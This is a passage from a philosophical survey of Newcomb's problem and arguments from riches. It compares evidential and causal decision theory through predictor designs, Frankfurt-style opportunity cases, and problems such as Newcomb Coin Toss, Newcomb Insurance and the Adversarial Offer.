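A realistic predictor would rely on a complicated mix of such common causes. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading and diet. The predictor might use church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores, and the participants would have little idea why any of these helped. Neal argues that two-boxing would clearly be right if a participant knew exactly how her choice was connected with the forecast, whatever the connection was, so it must also be right when she does not know. In his book, Ahmed rejects this last step. He holds that an agent who learns the common cause faces a different problem, because her choice is no longer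 a sign of what is in the box, and that it can be rational to choose differently in different problems. This disagreement is about which choice is rational and does not give one-boxers a better explanation of their wealth.

**The policy itself.** Now suppose that the predictor inspects the agent's decision rule and fills the box if the rule is to take only one box. Eva's opportunities are then an effect of her policy, which makes her rich by getting the box filled. Her opportunities therefore don't compete with her policy as an explanation of her wealth, just as the clearing of an infection doesn't compete with the antibiotic as an explanation of a patient's recovery.

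*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) criticises causal decision theory for treating an agent's act as independent of the forecast, even though both have the same source. A causal reasoner does this because she evaluates the act separately from the disposition that produced it and leaves her own decision function out of her causal map.

Causal reasoners can accept this account of where Eva's money comes from and still reject B2, the premise that the rationality of her advice best explains it. Suppose a donor scans people's brains and gives a million dollars to anyone whose policy is to burn a banknote every morning. The policy makes people rich and would be worth adopting before the scan, but that is because the donor rewards it. It does not follow that someone who already has her million acts rationally each time she burns a banknote. So when the predictor bases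 its prediction on the policy, the wealth gap is good evidence that one-boxing is a profitable policy, but one-boxers need a further argument to show that the act is rational.

Wells's property E could belong to either of the last two structures. If E is something like a temperament that inclines people to one-box, his comparison with blue eyes is good. If E is the form that a settled disposition to one-box takes in the brain, the scanner detects Eva's policy, and the comparison fails because her eye colour was not related to her wealth in that way. Wells says only that one-boxers tend to have E, which is compatible with both. His claim that Eva had better opportunities than Casey is true in either case, but it competes with her policy as an explanation only if E is something like a temperament.

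### How a predictor could work

Neal argues that some kinds of predictor are much easier to build than others. One that sorts people into categories requires only money, patience and a willingness to deceive. It infers an agent's policy from the policy's causes, or from other effects of those causes, so it fits the common-cause structure. Neal thinks this method could be accurate enough for the two theories to disagree, but not near-perfect, because a person's choice might depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation.

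Neal argues that the predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail to be right 99.99% of the time. Neal assumes that having a mind depends on how a system functions, not on what it is made of. A good enough simulation would then be conscious, and it would not know that it was a simulation. Anyone deciding which boxes to take would therefore have to allow that she might be the simulated participant, whose decision determines whether the predictor puts the million in the real participant's box.

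Suppose that she gives each possibility a probability of one half, and that she wants the real participant to be rich in either case. If she is the real participant, one-boxing loses $1,000. If she is the simulation, one-boxing gains the real participant $1,000,000. Therefore

U(one-boxing) − U(two-boxing) = ½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

and causal decision theory recommends one-boxing too. The agent's way of deciding certainly explains the opportunity here, because the predictor fills the box in response to the very same reasoning. But causal and evidential reasoners both one-box, so there is no wealth gap between them to explain.

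If Neal is right, one-boxers face a dilemma. When the predictor uses categories, followers of the two theories earn different rewards, but their opportunities explain the difference. If he uses simulation instead, their policy explains their opportunities, but they no longer earn different rewards. The dilemma depends on disputable assumptions. Neal accepts that a simulated participant who didn't care about the real one would have no reason to one-box for her sake, so a causal reasoner would two-box as usual. If simulations cannot be conscious, the participant can be sure she is real, and Neal would treat the case like prediction by category.

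There may be methods other than these two. A moderately accurate predictor could read a resolution that an agent had written down, and so learn her policy without simulating her. Neal also notes that a predictor could easily copy an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer and get a perfect forecast by running the copy in the same artificial surroundings. Neal treats that as a different problem, partly because it is unclear whether the program and its copy would be two conscious beings or one.

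### What it means to have had no opportunity

So far "opportunity" has meant the set of outcomes open to an agent in her circumstance, but two-boxers have often relied on the word's less precise, ordinary sense. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce defended them by endorsing a reply that goes back to Gibbard and Harper, which Ahmed calls the *opportunity defence*. On this defence, the two-boxers' lower average earnings have no bearing on whether they chose rationally, because a two-boxer who left with $1,000 never had the opportunity to make more.

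Ahmed argues that this defence is not open to anyone who accepts the usual verdict on a kind of example that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced to the free will debate in 1969. Frankfurt was attacking the principle that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. In his story, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, and will force him to do it only if Jones decides against it. Jones decides on his own to do it, so Black never interferes. Frankfurt held that Jones is responsible for what he did even though he could not have done anything else.

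One weakness of this version is that Jones could at least have *decided* differently. Later authors therefore let Black act on an earlier sign of the decision. Ahmed adapts one of these stories step by step. In it, Jones votes in the 2008 US presidential election by pressing a button marked M for McCain or O for Obama.

1. Black has put a chip in Jones's brain that detects a neural pattern, N\*. The pattern always occurs a few seconds before a person decides to press M, though it does not guarantee that decision. If the chip detected N\*, Black would make Jones choose Obama. It never does, and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. On the usual verdict, Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.
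2. The chip only monitors Jones, and Black cannot interfere. Jones now has an opportunity to vote for McCain.
3. Black cannot control Jones, but he can control the voting machine. If the chip detected N\*, he would reprogram the machine so that both buttons recorded a vote for Obama. Jones has an opportunity to press M, because nobody would stop him, but he still has no opportunity to record a vote for McCain.
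4. The machine pays money instead of recording votes. Pressing O pays $1,000 and pressing M pays nothing. But if the chip detects N\*, Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000. Jones knows all this. He presses O, the chip never detects N\*, and he gets $1,000.

The fourth case is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M corresponds to one-boxing. Pressing O always pays $1,000 more than pressing M would have paid, but everyone who presses M gets the million. An evidential reasoner will press M if she thinks the chip detects N\* in fewer than 99.9% of the people who press O.

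Black controls the machine in the fourth case just as he did in the third. If he deprived Jones of any opportunity to vote for McCain, Ahmed reasons, he has also deprived him of any opportunity to press M without getting the million. Write Can(p) for "Jones has an opportunity to bring about an outcome in which p is true". Then we have two premises and a conclusion:

- not Can(Jones presses M and does not get the million)
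- Can(Jones presses M)
- therefore Can(Jones gets the million)

The inference needs only weak assumptions about the logic of opportunities. If a person can do one thing, and cannot do it without a second thing happening, he can bring about the second. So Jones had an opportunity to make a million dollars, and he cannot excuse his poverty by saying he lacked one.

An obvious objection is that Jones could not have pressed M either, because his brain never had N\*, the pattern that comes before pressing M. Ahmed replies that a person's own brain state does not take away his opportunities in the way that another person's interference does. He adds that Jones could have waited, and N\* might have occurred later. He also suggests that N\* need not be necessary for pressing M, as long as it is very likely to precede it. Black would then have made it extremely unlikely, though not impossible, that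 Jones presses M and misses the million. Ahmed uses an example to show that this is enough to remove an opportunity. Jones is in a room whose only door has a combination lock with 100 million settings, and he does not know the combination. He might guess it by luck, but nobody would seriously say that he has an opportunity to leave.

### The causal reasoner's best reply

The best reply on behalf of causal reasoners, which Ahmed discusses at length, defines opportunities by what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. On this definition, Jones has an opportunity to get the million only if he has an option that would have got him the million, holding fixed everything his choice does not influence. The chip had not detected N\* when he chose, and his choice did not influence that. If he had pressed M, he would have received nothing. Jones therefore had an opportunity to press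 M but no opportunity to get the million.

This answers the argument, but it conflicts with the usual verdict that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain in the first case. There, too, the chip had detected nothing. If we hold that fixed and suppose that Jones had decided to vote for McCain, Black would not have interfered and Jones would have voted for McCain. So Jones did have the opportunity. Ahmed accepts this reply, because he set out to prove only that if Black deprives Jones of an opportunity in the first case, the opportunity defence fails in the fourth. Causal reasoners can give up the usual verdict if they have no other reason to accept it. If they want to keep it, they will have to say that Jones lacks the opportunity in one sense but has it in a counterfactual sense, and that only the counterfactual sense matters for judging decisions.

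Ahmed doubts that the counterfactual sense can do this job. In Frankfurt's story, Black would have forced Jones to act as he did if Jones had decided otherwise, so Jones had no opportunity to do otherwise even in the counterfactual sense. Yet Jones still seems responsible for what he did. Someone who freely two-boxes might likewise be responsible for his relative poverty, whatever he would have got by one-boxing. Ahmed also uses William MacAskill's example in which the opaque box holds either nothing or a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. He thinks it reasonable to blame a person who takes both, even though she could no longer have saved the children if the predictor foresaw her choice. He offers these cases as reasons for suspicion, not as proof.

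The unequal stakes weaken the example of the children. If the agent assigns even a one-in-a-billion probability to one-boxing somehow bringing about the wish, one-boxing saves a thousandth of a life in expectation, which is worth more than a stick of gum. A causal reasoner with this doubt would one-box too, and would blame someone who did not. We can therefore learn little from the example about agents who are certain that they cannot affect the box.

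Jones's case also differs from the usual Newcomb problem in its timing. Neal requires that the participant have ample time to think *after* the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thinking could influence the forecast. The chip detects N\* only about seven seconds before Jones decides, so most of his deliberation comes before the detection and may help to cause the pattern. To that extent, he had an opportunity to get the million in a sense that causal reasoners recognise, which may be part of why his complaint sounds hollow. Casey had no such opportunity while she was deliberating, because her predictor had finished his work the day before.

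More importantly, a two-boxer can explain her poverty without showing that she isn't responsible for it. Ahmed's argument is effective against a two-boxer who asks us to *excuse* her poverty because she never had a chance at the million. But a two-boxer who only wants to reject B2 just needs a difference between Eva and Casey that accounts for their wealth, and it is enough that Eva's box was usually full and Casey's was usually empty. Wells states his condition in terms of circumstances, so it is unaffected if we stop using the word "opportunity". His explanation could be weaker if the boxes were full or empty because of the policies themselves, which depends on how the predictor made his forecasts.

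## Tests in which opportunities are meant to be equal

Newcomb's problem cannot satisfy the equal-opportunity condition, so Wells devised a problem in which a fair coin determines how much money is on offer and evidential reasoners still end up poorer than causal reasoners. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) argues in the other direction, using a problem in which a causal reasoner makes a purchase that loses money on average, although she could have declined at no cost.

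### Paying not to look

Wells leads up to his problem with an easier one, *Viewcomb*. The boxes and the predictor are those of Newcomb's problem, but the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and must pay a fee to choose without looking. Casey looks, and takes both boxes whatever she sees. Eva would do the same if she looked, because her choice would no longer be evidence about what is in the box. She prefers not to look because people who take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty, whereas if she doesn't look she will take one box and can expect a million dollars. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, she would pay up to $799,000 not to look, which is the difference between the evidential values of one-boxing and two-boxing.

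According to a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if the cost is negligible. Eva's choice violates this principle, and many people will find her choice odd. Even so, causal reasoners cannot use Viewcomb to argue from riches, because Eva is richer than Casey even after she has paid. Someone who looked and then took only the opaque box would be richer still, even though everyone agrees that it is irrational to leave behind $1,000 after seeing what is in the other box. The predictor still determines who finds the million, much as the observer of eye colour did in Bluecomb.

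### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells's main problem starts from Coin Toss, where the box holds either a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent either takes the box for free or pays $3,000 for it. After the distributor fills the box, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for it and sets a light by the following rules.

| | Forecast: she takes it free | Forecast: she buys it |
|---|---|---|
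| Box holds the check | Light on | A coin toss decides |
| Box holds the invoice | A coin toss decides | Light off |

At the first stage, the agent either looks at the light for free or pays $2,000 to go ahead without seeing it. At the second stage, she either buys the box or takes it for free. The light does not affect what is in the box.

Suppose for simplicity that the predictor never errs, and that Eva has looked and found the light on. If she buys the box, he predicted that she would, and the light would then have been off if the box held the invoice. So buying means a certain gain of $3,000. If she takes the box free, he predicted that instead, and there is still a one-in-three chance that it holds the invoice, so her average gain is about $2,667. Now suppose that the light is off. If she takes the box free, it certainly holds the invoice, and she loses $4,000. If she buys it, there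 is a one-in-three chance that it holds the check, so her average loss is about $3,667. Buying is therefore the better news whether the light is on or off.

Wells repeats the calculation for a predictor who is right 99% of the time. With the light on, buying the box has an evidential value of about $2,900 and taking it for free about $2,700. With the light off, the values are about −$3,700 and −$3,900, respectively. So Eva will pay $3,000 for a box she could take for free, whether the light is on or off.

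Before she has seen the light, she hopes she will not do this. At that point her choice is no evidence about the distributor's coin, so V(buying) is −$2,000 and V(taking it free) is $1,000. She knows that she will buy if she looks, and that she will stick to her present preference if she does not. Looking is therefore worth −$2,000 to her, while paying the fee is worth $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000, so she pays.

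For Casey, taking the box for free is better by $3,000, whatever it holds and whatever the light shows. She knows that looking won't change her mind, so she has no reason to pay. Over many months, the two women's results are as follows.

| | Check | Invoice | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva pays the fee and takes the box free | $4,000 | −$6,000 | −$1,000 |
| Casey looks and takes the box free | $6,000 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |

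Casey and Eva each get the check in half the months, because the coin lands before the predictor arrives. Wells infers that causal decision theory gives rational advice here and evidential decision theory does not, so he gives up evidential decision theory. He adds that causal reasoners now have their own taunt for one-boxers, "why ya poor?" Eva envies Casey in this problem because of the decisions Casey makes, whereas Casey envied Eva in Newcomb's problem because of what the predictor gave her.

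The example needs a much better predictor than Newcomb's problem does. The check is worth $10,000 more than the invoice, so buying is the better news only if it raises the probability of the check by more than 30 percentage points, enough to cover the price. If the predictor is right with probability *r* whichever choice she makes, Wells's rules imply that buying raises the probability by

(2r − 1) / [(3 − 2r)(1 + 2r)]

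under either light. This comes to 32 points at 99% reliability but only 24 points at 90%, and it passes 30 points at about 97%. With a less reliable predictor Eva would take the box free, as Casey does. Little depends on this, however, since a price of $1,000 would lower the threshold to about 70%.

### Who should be compared with whom

Eva pays the fee to avoid buying the box, so the table above includes no buyers. The rounded averages below, calculated from the rules at 99% reliability, show how people would fare if they looked at the light and then bought the box.

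| | Light on | Light off | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who look and buy | $2,900 (25% of rounds) | −$3,700 (75%) | −$2,000 |
| People who look and take it free | $2,700 (75% of rounds) | −$3,900 (25%) | $1,000 |

Buyers are about $200 ahead under each light but $3,000 behind overall, because they see the light off much more often. In Bluecomb, an evidential reasoner could defend her choice by comparing only people who had observed the same things. If she makes the same comparison here, buying looks right under both lights. But among people who see the light on, buyers find the check 99% of the time and non-buyers only 67% of the time. This difference in luck is worth about $3,200, slightly more than buyers waste on the price. Comparing only people who saw the same light therefore brings back the inequality that the fair coin was supposed to remove.

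Frank Arntzenius had earlier proposed an example with the same pattern. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game an agent must bet either on the Yankees, to win $1 or lose $2, or on the Red Sox, to win $2 or lose $1. Before she chooses, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. If she hears that she will win, a bet on the Red Sox pays $2 instead of $1, and if she hears that she will lose, it loses $1 instead of $2. An evidential reasoner therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents per game, while someone who always bets on the Yankees gains an average of 70 cents.

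Several philosophers, including Ahmed and Price, found the flaw in this argument. Before the predictor speaks, an evidential reasoner also prefers to back the Yankees. Afterwards, among people who have heard the same news, those who back the Red Sox do better. Arntzenius's argument against evidential reasoners combines these two points of view. Wells's fee avoids this difficulty because Eva pays it before she sees the light, when her own standards recommend paying. Adding a similar fee to Arntzenius's example would not help, because a causal reasoner who understood herself would also pay to silence the predictor. She cannot count on always backing the Yankees, because if she expected to back them and heard that she was going to lose, she would infer that they were going to lose and want to switch.

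### Does Eva merely lack the power to bind herself?

If Eva could settle both stages in advance, she would decide to look and then take the box free, and she would earn as much as Casey. Wells describes a version in which the agent can do this by writing both decisions on a card and handing it to a proxy, who carries them out while she watches from a soundproof glass cell. The version he uses against evidential decision theory has no proxy, and the agent has strong evidence that at the second stage she will do whatever she then thinks is rational. Following the philosopher John Pollock, Wells counts a course of action as an option only if the agent is certain that she would carry it out if she tried. Eva has good reason to doubt that she would carry out the profitable plan, so it is not one of her options.

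Arntzenius, Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that bad results of this kind do not count against a theory if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Such results show only that the ability to bind oneself is useful. Wells's main answer, as noted earlier, is that an inability both women share cannot explain why Eva does worse.

Defenders of evidential decision theory can try to improve on the explanation by pointing out that, unlike Casey, Eva needs to bind herself. In the same way, two people may both be without glasses, but if only one of them is short-sighted, only she walks into the door. This difference hardly helps Eva's theory, however. She needs to bind herself because evidential decision theory will recommend buying the box after she has seen the light, and she already regards buying it then as a mistake.

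Wells also rejects the principle behind the objection. An agent who can bind herself has more options than one who cannot, so she faces a different decision problem. He sees no reason why a theory's good results in one problem should make up for its bad results in another. He finds plausible a weaker principle from the philosopher Christopher Meacham, that if *no* theory can avoid a bad result unless agents can bind themselves, the result does not count against any particular theory. But causal decision theory avoids the loss in Newcomb Coin Toss even when agents cannot bind themselves, so the weaker principle does not apply to Eva's loss.

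### Ahmed's response

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has described a decision problem where evidential reasoners do worse than causal reasoners given equal opportunities. He derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that evidential reasoners do at least as well as causal reasoners in each, though typically with better opportunities. He also claims that in a further case, causal reasoners end up poorer than evidential reasoners despite having the same opportunities.

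Dividing up the example can make Eva's loss disappear. If Eva and Casey each choose a plan for both stages at once, they choose the same plan. If they face only the second stage, Eva averages $200 more than Casey whether the light is already on or off, though she also finds the check more often. That leaves the first stage, where Eva pays and Casey does not.

According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects that the comparison at this stage is unequal. Eva knows that she will later follow evidential decision theory, and Casey knows that she will later follow causal decision theory, so they have different evidence relevant to their present choice. A causal reasoner who expected to become an evidential reasoner before the second stage would also pay the fee.

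Wells's own definitions give the complaint some basis, because a circumstance concerns only the effects of what the agent does *now*. Suppose the box holds the check. If Eva looked at the light, she would then buy the box and gain $3,000, whereas Casey would gain $6,000 by looking. So their circumstances at the first stage are strictly different. Wells can reply that the difference comes from what Eva herself would do, and that an agent's own later decisions should not excuse her the way an unlucky coin toss would.

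Weatherson thinks the complaint proves too much. In Newcomb's problem, too, the agents have different beliefs. A causal reasoner thinks the opaque box is empty, and an evidential reasoner thinks it is full, because each expects to follow her own theory. If differences of this kind made an argument from riches unfair, the original argument for one-boxing would be unfair as well. (Weatherson's own signalling game avoids the complaint by giving every player the same beliefs.)

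An evidentialist might answer that two people could face Newcomb's problem without knowing which theory they will follow, and so begin with the same beliefs. But we can make the same change to Newcomb Coin Toss. Suppose that neither Eva nor Casey has thought about how seeing the light will affect her, and that both expect to take the box free. Both then look at the light, and Eva buys. She averages −$2,000, which is $3,000 less than Casey. Eva's loss therefore doesn't come from knowing her own theory, since that knowledge lets her reduce the loss by paying the fee. Ahmed's complaint about beliefs does not excuse her loss, though she can still say that under each light she did better than the people who took the box free.

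### Newcomb Insurance

Ahmed's 2014 book already contained a two-stage problem meant as an objection to causal reasoning. In *Newcomb Insurance*, which Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if a very reliable predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before anyone opens the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

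| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet that he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet that he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet that he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet that he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

At the second stage everyone should bet that the predictor was right. Knowing this, a causal reasoner may take either one box or two at the first stage, depending on what she thinks he forecast. So she will follow the plan in the first or third row. Yet under either forecast, the fourth row pays $50 more than the first, and the second row pays $50 more than the third. Two-boxers say that nobody should choose an act knowing that some identifiable alternative would have been better. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts, where causal reasoners violate it.

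Schwarz replies that an agent controls only her present act and should treat her later acts as she would treat another person's. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by defecting whatever the other does. Both may do as well as they can and still end up worse off than if both had cooperated, because neither can bring about the better result alone. Similarly, the agent in Newcomb Insurance can never choose a whole row of the table.

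This reply is reasonable, but it also applies to Eva. The plan she follows in Newcomb Coin Toss is $2,000 worse in every circumstance than looking and taking the box free, but she cannot choose that better plan at the first stage. Causal reasoners who accept Schwarz's reply therefore cannot criticise her for paying the fee. They have to criticise her because, at the second stage, she would have paid $3,000 for a box she could have taken free, just because the purchase is good news.

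Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, also shows that the power to bind oneself can be harmful. He adds an option to Newcomb Insurance that lets the agent toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee that she will toss the coin but not how it will land. On his preferred version of causal decision theory, an agent who makes her two choices separately will one-box and expect $125. If she had to choose a complete plan, one-boxing would no longer be a stable choice. She would toss the coin and average $75, because the predictor would be less likely to have filled her box. This supports Wells's claim that agents with and without the power to bind themselves face different problems.

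### An offer the buyer could decline

Oesterheld and Conitzer designed their problem so that a causal reasoner would volunteer to lose money. They concede that any theory will do worse than some rival in a problem that rewards people simply for following the rival. But such a reward cannot make someone lose money if she is free to walk away with what she has. Also, if causal reasoners will hand over money in a certain situation, other people have a reason to create it, whereas nobody has a reason to offer strangers a box with a million dollars in it.

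In the *Adversarial Offer*, a buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1, or neither. Yesterday the seller forecast what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Both believe the forecast is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about her own average winnings and has no random device that the seller cannot predict.

| | Forecast: box 1 | Forecast: box 2 | Forecast: neither |
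|---|---|---|---|
| Buying box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buying box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buying neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The box a buyer chooses contains $3 only if the forecast was wrong, which has a probability of 0.25. The box is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average but costs $1, so buyers lose an average of $0.25. An evidential reasoner buys nothing.

A causal reasoner asks how probable it is that each box holds money, without treating her own purchase as evidence. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be her probabilities that the seller forecast box 1, box 2 and neither. Box 1 holds money unless the seller forecast box 1, so the probability that it does is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. For that box,

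U(buying) ≥ ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50

while declining is worth nothing. She buys. As soon as she has paid, she takes the purchase into account, puts the chance of finding money at 25%, and agrees with the seller that the box is worth less than she paid.

### Does the opportunity reply still work?

In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can say that she took all the money available to her. To see whether Casey can say the same here, suppose that she always settles on box 1, Eva always declines, and the seller's errors are split equally between the two wrong forecasts. The averages below are what each option would have paid in the rounds each woman faces, with her actual result in bold.

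| | Buying box 1 | Buying box 2 | Buying neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey's rounds | **−$0.25** | about $1.63 | $0 |
| Eva's rounds | about $1.63 | about $1.63 | **$0** |

Casey has picked the worst option in her row. She could have kept her money in every round, and in most rounds she could have made $2 by buying the other box. The excuse that she never had a chance to do better is false here, even in the counterfactual sense that causal reasoners insist on.

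But Eva has picked the worst option in her row too. The seller usually expects her to decline and fills both boxes, so she usually passes up a sure profit of $2. Eva also faces the better circumstances more often than the other woman does. A causal reasoner may therefore claim that the offer fails the equal-opportunity condition, just as Newcomb's problem does.

Whether the sums from the previous section support this claim depends on which option we hold fixed. If we hold it fixed at buying box 1, Eva's better circumstances put her about $1.88 ahead and her choice costs her about $1.63, which leaves the actual gap of $0.25. If we hold it fixed at declining, the circumstances make no difference, because declining pays zero in all of them, and the choices account for the whole gap. The two methods agree in Newcomb's problem because two-boxing adds the same $1,000 in both circumstances.

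The second method seems more relevant to why Eva is richer. If she had faced Casey's boxes, she would have ended up with the same amount. But Blue would have been poor with Green's eyes, and the Eva of the original Newcomb problem would have been poor with Casey's boxes. In the Adversarial Offer, Eva has better opportunities but gains nothing from them, so they are a poor explanation of her wealth. Her opportunities do show that Casey could have profited by buying if the seller had not foreseen the purchase. Causal reasoners have therefore concentrated on whether the seller could foresee it and whether their theory implies that Casey should buy.

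### Randomising and other replies

Casey's simplest defence would be to choose unpredictably. At least one box is always full, so if she picks a box by tossing a fair coin and the seller cannot foresee the toss, she finds money at least half the time and gains at least $0.50 on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer give several reasons why this does not solve the problem. The seller does not need to be right 75% of the time. Any accuracy above 50% is enough if she adjusts the prize. A seller who is right 55% of the time can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A causal reasoner will still buy, because a 50% chance of $2.10 is worth more than a dollar, and the seller will still make about five cents per sale. Most people are at least that predictable. One online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against humans had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.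 And if the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller who has its source code can predict it perfectly.

Second, standard causal decision theory never *requires* anyone to toss a coin. The causal value of a toss that only decides between two boxes is an average of their causal values, so it cannot be higher than that of the better box. Casey may randomise if she is indifferent between the boxes, but she may also choose by alphabetical order. If one box always contained an extra cent, she might not be indifferent.

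Third, the seller can discourage randomising. Suppose she watches the buyer and empties both boxes if the buyer tosses a coin. Tossing the coin now *causes* a loss, so a causal reasoner will choose a box without tossing one, and the seller profits as before. Causal reasoners may object that this seller penalises a way of choosing, but the buyer is still free to decline and would lose nothing by doing so.

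A different defence is to deny that causal decision theory recommends buying. Many causal reasoners hold that a rational choice must be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still has the highest causal value once the agent takes into account that she will make it. No option in the Adversarial Offer is ratifiable. If Casey knows that she will buy box 1, box 2 looks better, and if she knows that she will decline, both boxes are probably full, so buying one looks better. On the view Schwarz defends, an agent without a ratifiable option can only remain undecided. She will still do something, perhaps because of a brain process she does not control, but she does not rationally choose it.

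Whether indecision protects Casey depends on what the seller can foresee, a distinction Schwarz draws in his discussion of Newcomb Insurance. If the seller can foresee only that Casey will be undecided, the seller has to guess, and Casey makes a profit when she takes one of the boxes. If the seller can also foresee which box Casey will end up taking, Casey loses money as before, but the theory neither requires nor forbids that purchase.

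Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves suggest a more promising change. Casey might consider several sets of probabilities for the contents of the boxes, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is. If she judges each option by the probabilities that are worst for it, buying either box looks bad, so she buys neither. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the probabilities are. But this means she has to give up the usual assumption that a rational agent maximises expected utility relative to one set of probabilities.

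### A certain loss

Casey can also insist that her purchase was good by her own measure, which gave an expected gain of at least $0.50. The expected loss of $0.25 follows only if she uses V. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognise that the two sides disagree about what to "expect", so they extend the example to make the loss certain.

The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will present the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she proposes to cancel Tuesday's offer if the buyer pays her $0.20. She does not try to forecast the buyer's answer to this proposal, and the buyer cannot commit herself in advance. On Monday, a buyer who reasons causally treats her own purchase on Tuesday like any other future event. As an onlooker would, she expects that she will buy a box and lose $0.25 on it. So she pays the $0.20, although she could have kept all her money by refusing both offers. Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential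 Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, also argues that causal reasoners accept guaranteed losses in some sequences of choices. He attributes this to the idea that agents have a special perspective on their own actions, from which they may ignore evidence that any observer would consider.

This example is very similar to Newcomb Coin Toss. Eva pays $2,000 to avoid a situation in which she would follow her own theory, and Casey pays $0.20 for the same reason. Each follows a plan that is worse in every circumstance than another plan, which she would prefer if she could bind herself. Wells's answer to the binding objection therefore applies to Casey too. Evidential reasoners cannot bind themselves on Monday either, yet they lose nothing, so by his standards Casey's loss counts against causal decision theory.

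Oesterheld and Conitzer think Casey's inconsistency is harder to defend than others. In Newcomb's problem, a causal reasoner would commit to one-boxing before the forecast but two-box after it, and the forecast explains the change. An evidential reasoner would commit to one-boxing before looking into two transparent boxes but take both after looking, because she would have new information. Eva could also appeal to new information, since she changes her mind about buying only if she sees the light. Between Monday and Tuesday, however, the seller does nothing and Casey learns nothing about the boxes. On Schwarz's view, Casey could answer that she controls the purchase on Tuesday but not on Monday.

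Casey's theory may leave her undecided on Tuesday, but in other sequences it gives her firm advice and she still loses. Gallow describes one in a comment on Schwarz's post. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then keep it or pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the series, with A following C. A predictor has forecast which box she will end up with. He left that box empty, put $100 in the next one and put a bill for $100 in the third. Suppose she picks A. If he forecast that she would keep it, exchanging gains her $40 and keeping gains her nothing. If he forecast that she would exchange it for B, exchanging costs her $60 and keeping costs her $100. Exchanging is $40 better either way, so a causal reasoner always pays. She finds B empty and is $60 poorer, though she could have picked B at the start and kept it.

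Schwarz agreed that she has to make the exchange if the predictor can foresee how she resolves her initial indecision, and he found the case worrying. Anyone who thinks Eva's $2,000 shows that she is irrational has to explain why Casey's $60 does not show the same about Casey. The claim that an agent controls only her present act does not explain the difference, because it would excuse them both.

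## When two agents face the same choice

In Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality*, the one-boxer Erica tells the two-boxer Chloe that Chloe's small winnings are evidence of an irrational choice. Chloe replies that she was unlucky, since another two-boxer, Chris, went home richer than Erica. Erica answers that they should ignore individual winners and ask what a one-boxer would make on average over repeated games. Averaging accounts for luck, but it leaves open what counts as playing the same game again. The opaque box may need to have the same contents each time, or the player may only need to know the same things when she chooses.

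Average reward depends on which situations we average over, and a different set of situations can put different people ahead. Schwarz imagines a dinner for decision theorists at which causal reasoners choose from a five-star menu, while evidential reasoners choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal reasoners eat better, but nobody would take this as support for causal decision theory. The guests face the same choice only if we describe it as "choosing from the menu" without saying what is on it. In the next three problems, it is harder to say what a fair description would leave out.

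### Betting on a game with a tip from a predictor

The bets on the Yankees and the Red Sox from the previous section come from Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, who first uses them without a predictor. Harry is 90% confident that the Yankees will win, so the expected returns of his two bets are:

Yankees: 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70

Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

Suppose Harry instead takes the possible states to be "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet". The Red Sox bet is then $1 better in each state, so it looks better whatever probabilities he gives them. But whether Harry wins depends on which bet he makes, so he is making the same mistake as the student who thought that going out dominated studying. Arntzenius explains the mistake by imagining a large population in which half the people always bet on the Yankees and the other half always bet on the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90%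 of the games whichever team people back, so the winner is uncorrelated with the bets. But 90% of the Yankees bets succeed, compared with 10% of the Red Sox bets.

Once we add the perfect predictor, its announcement leads an evidential reasoner to back the Red Sox every time. The results over 100 games are as follows.

| | Hears that she will win | Hears that she will lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
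| Always backs the Yankees | 90 games at $1 | 10 games at −$2 | $70 |
| Always backs the Red Sox | 10 games at $2 | 90 games at −$1 | −$70 |

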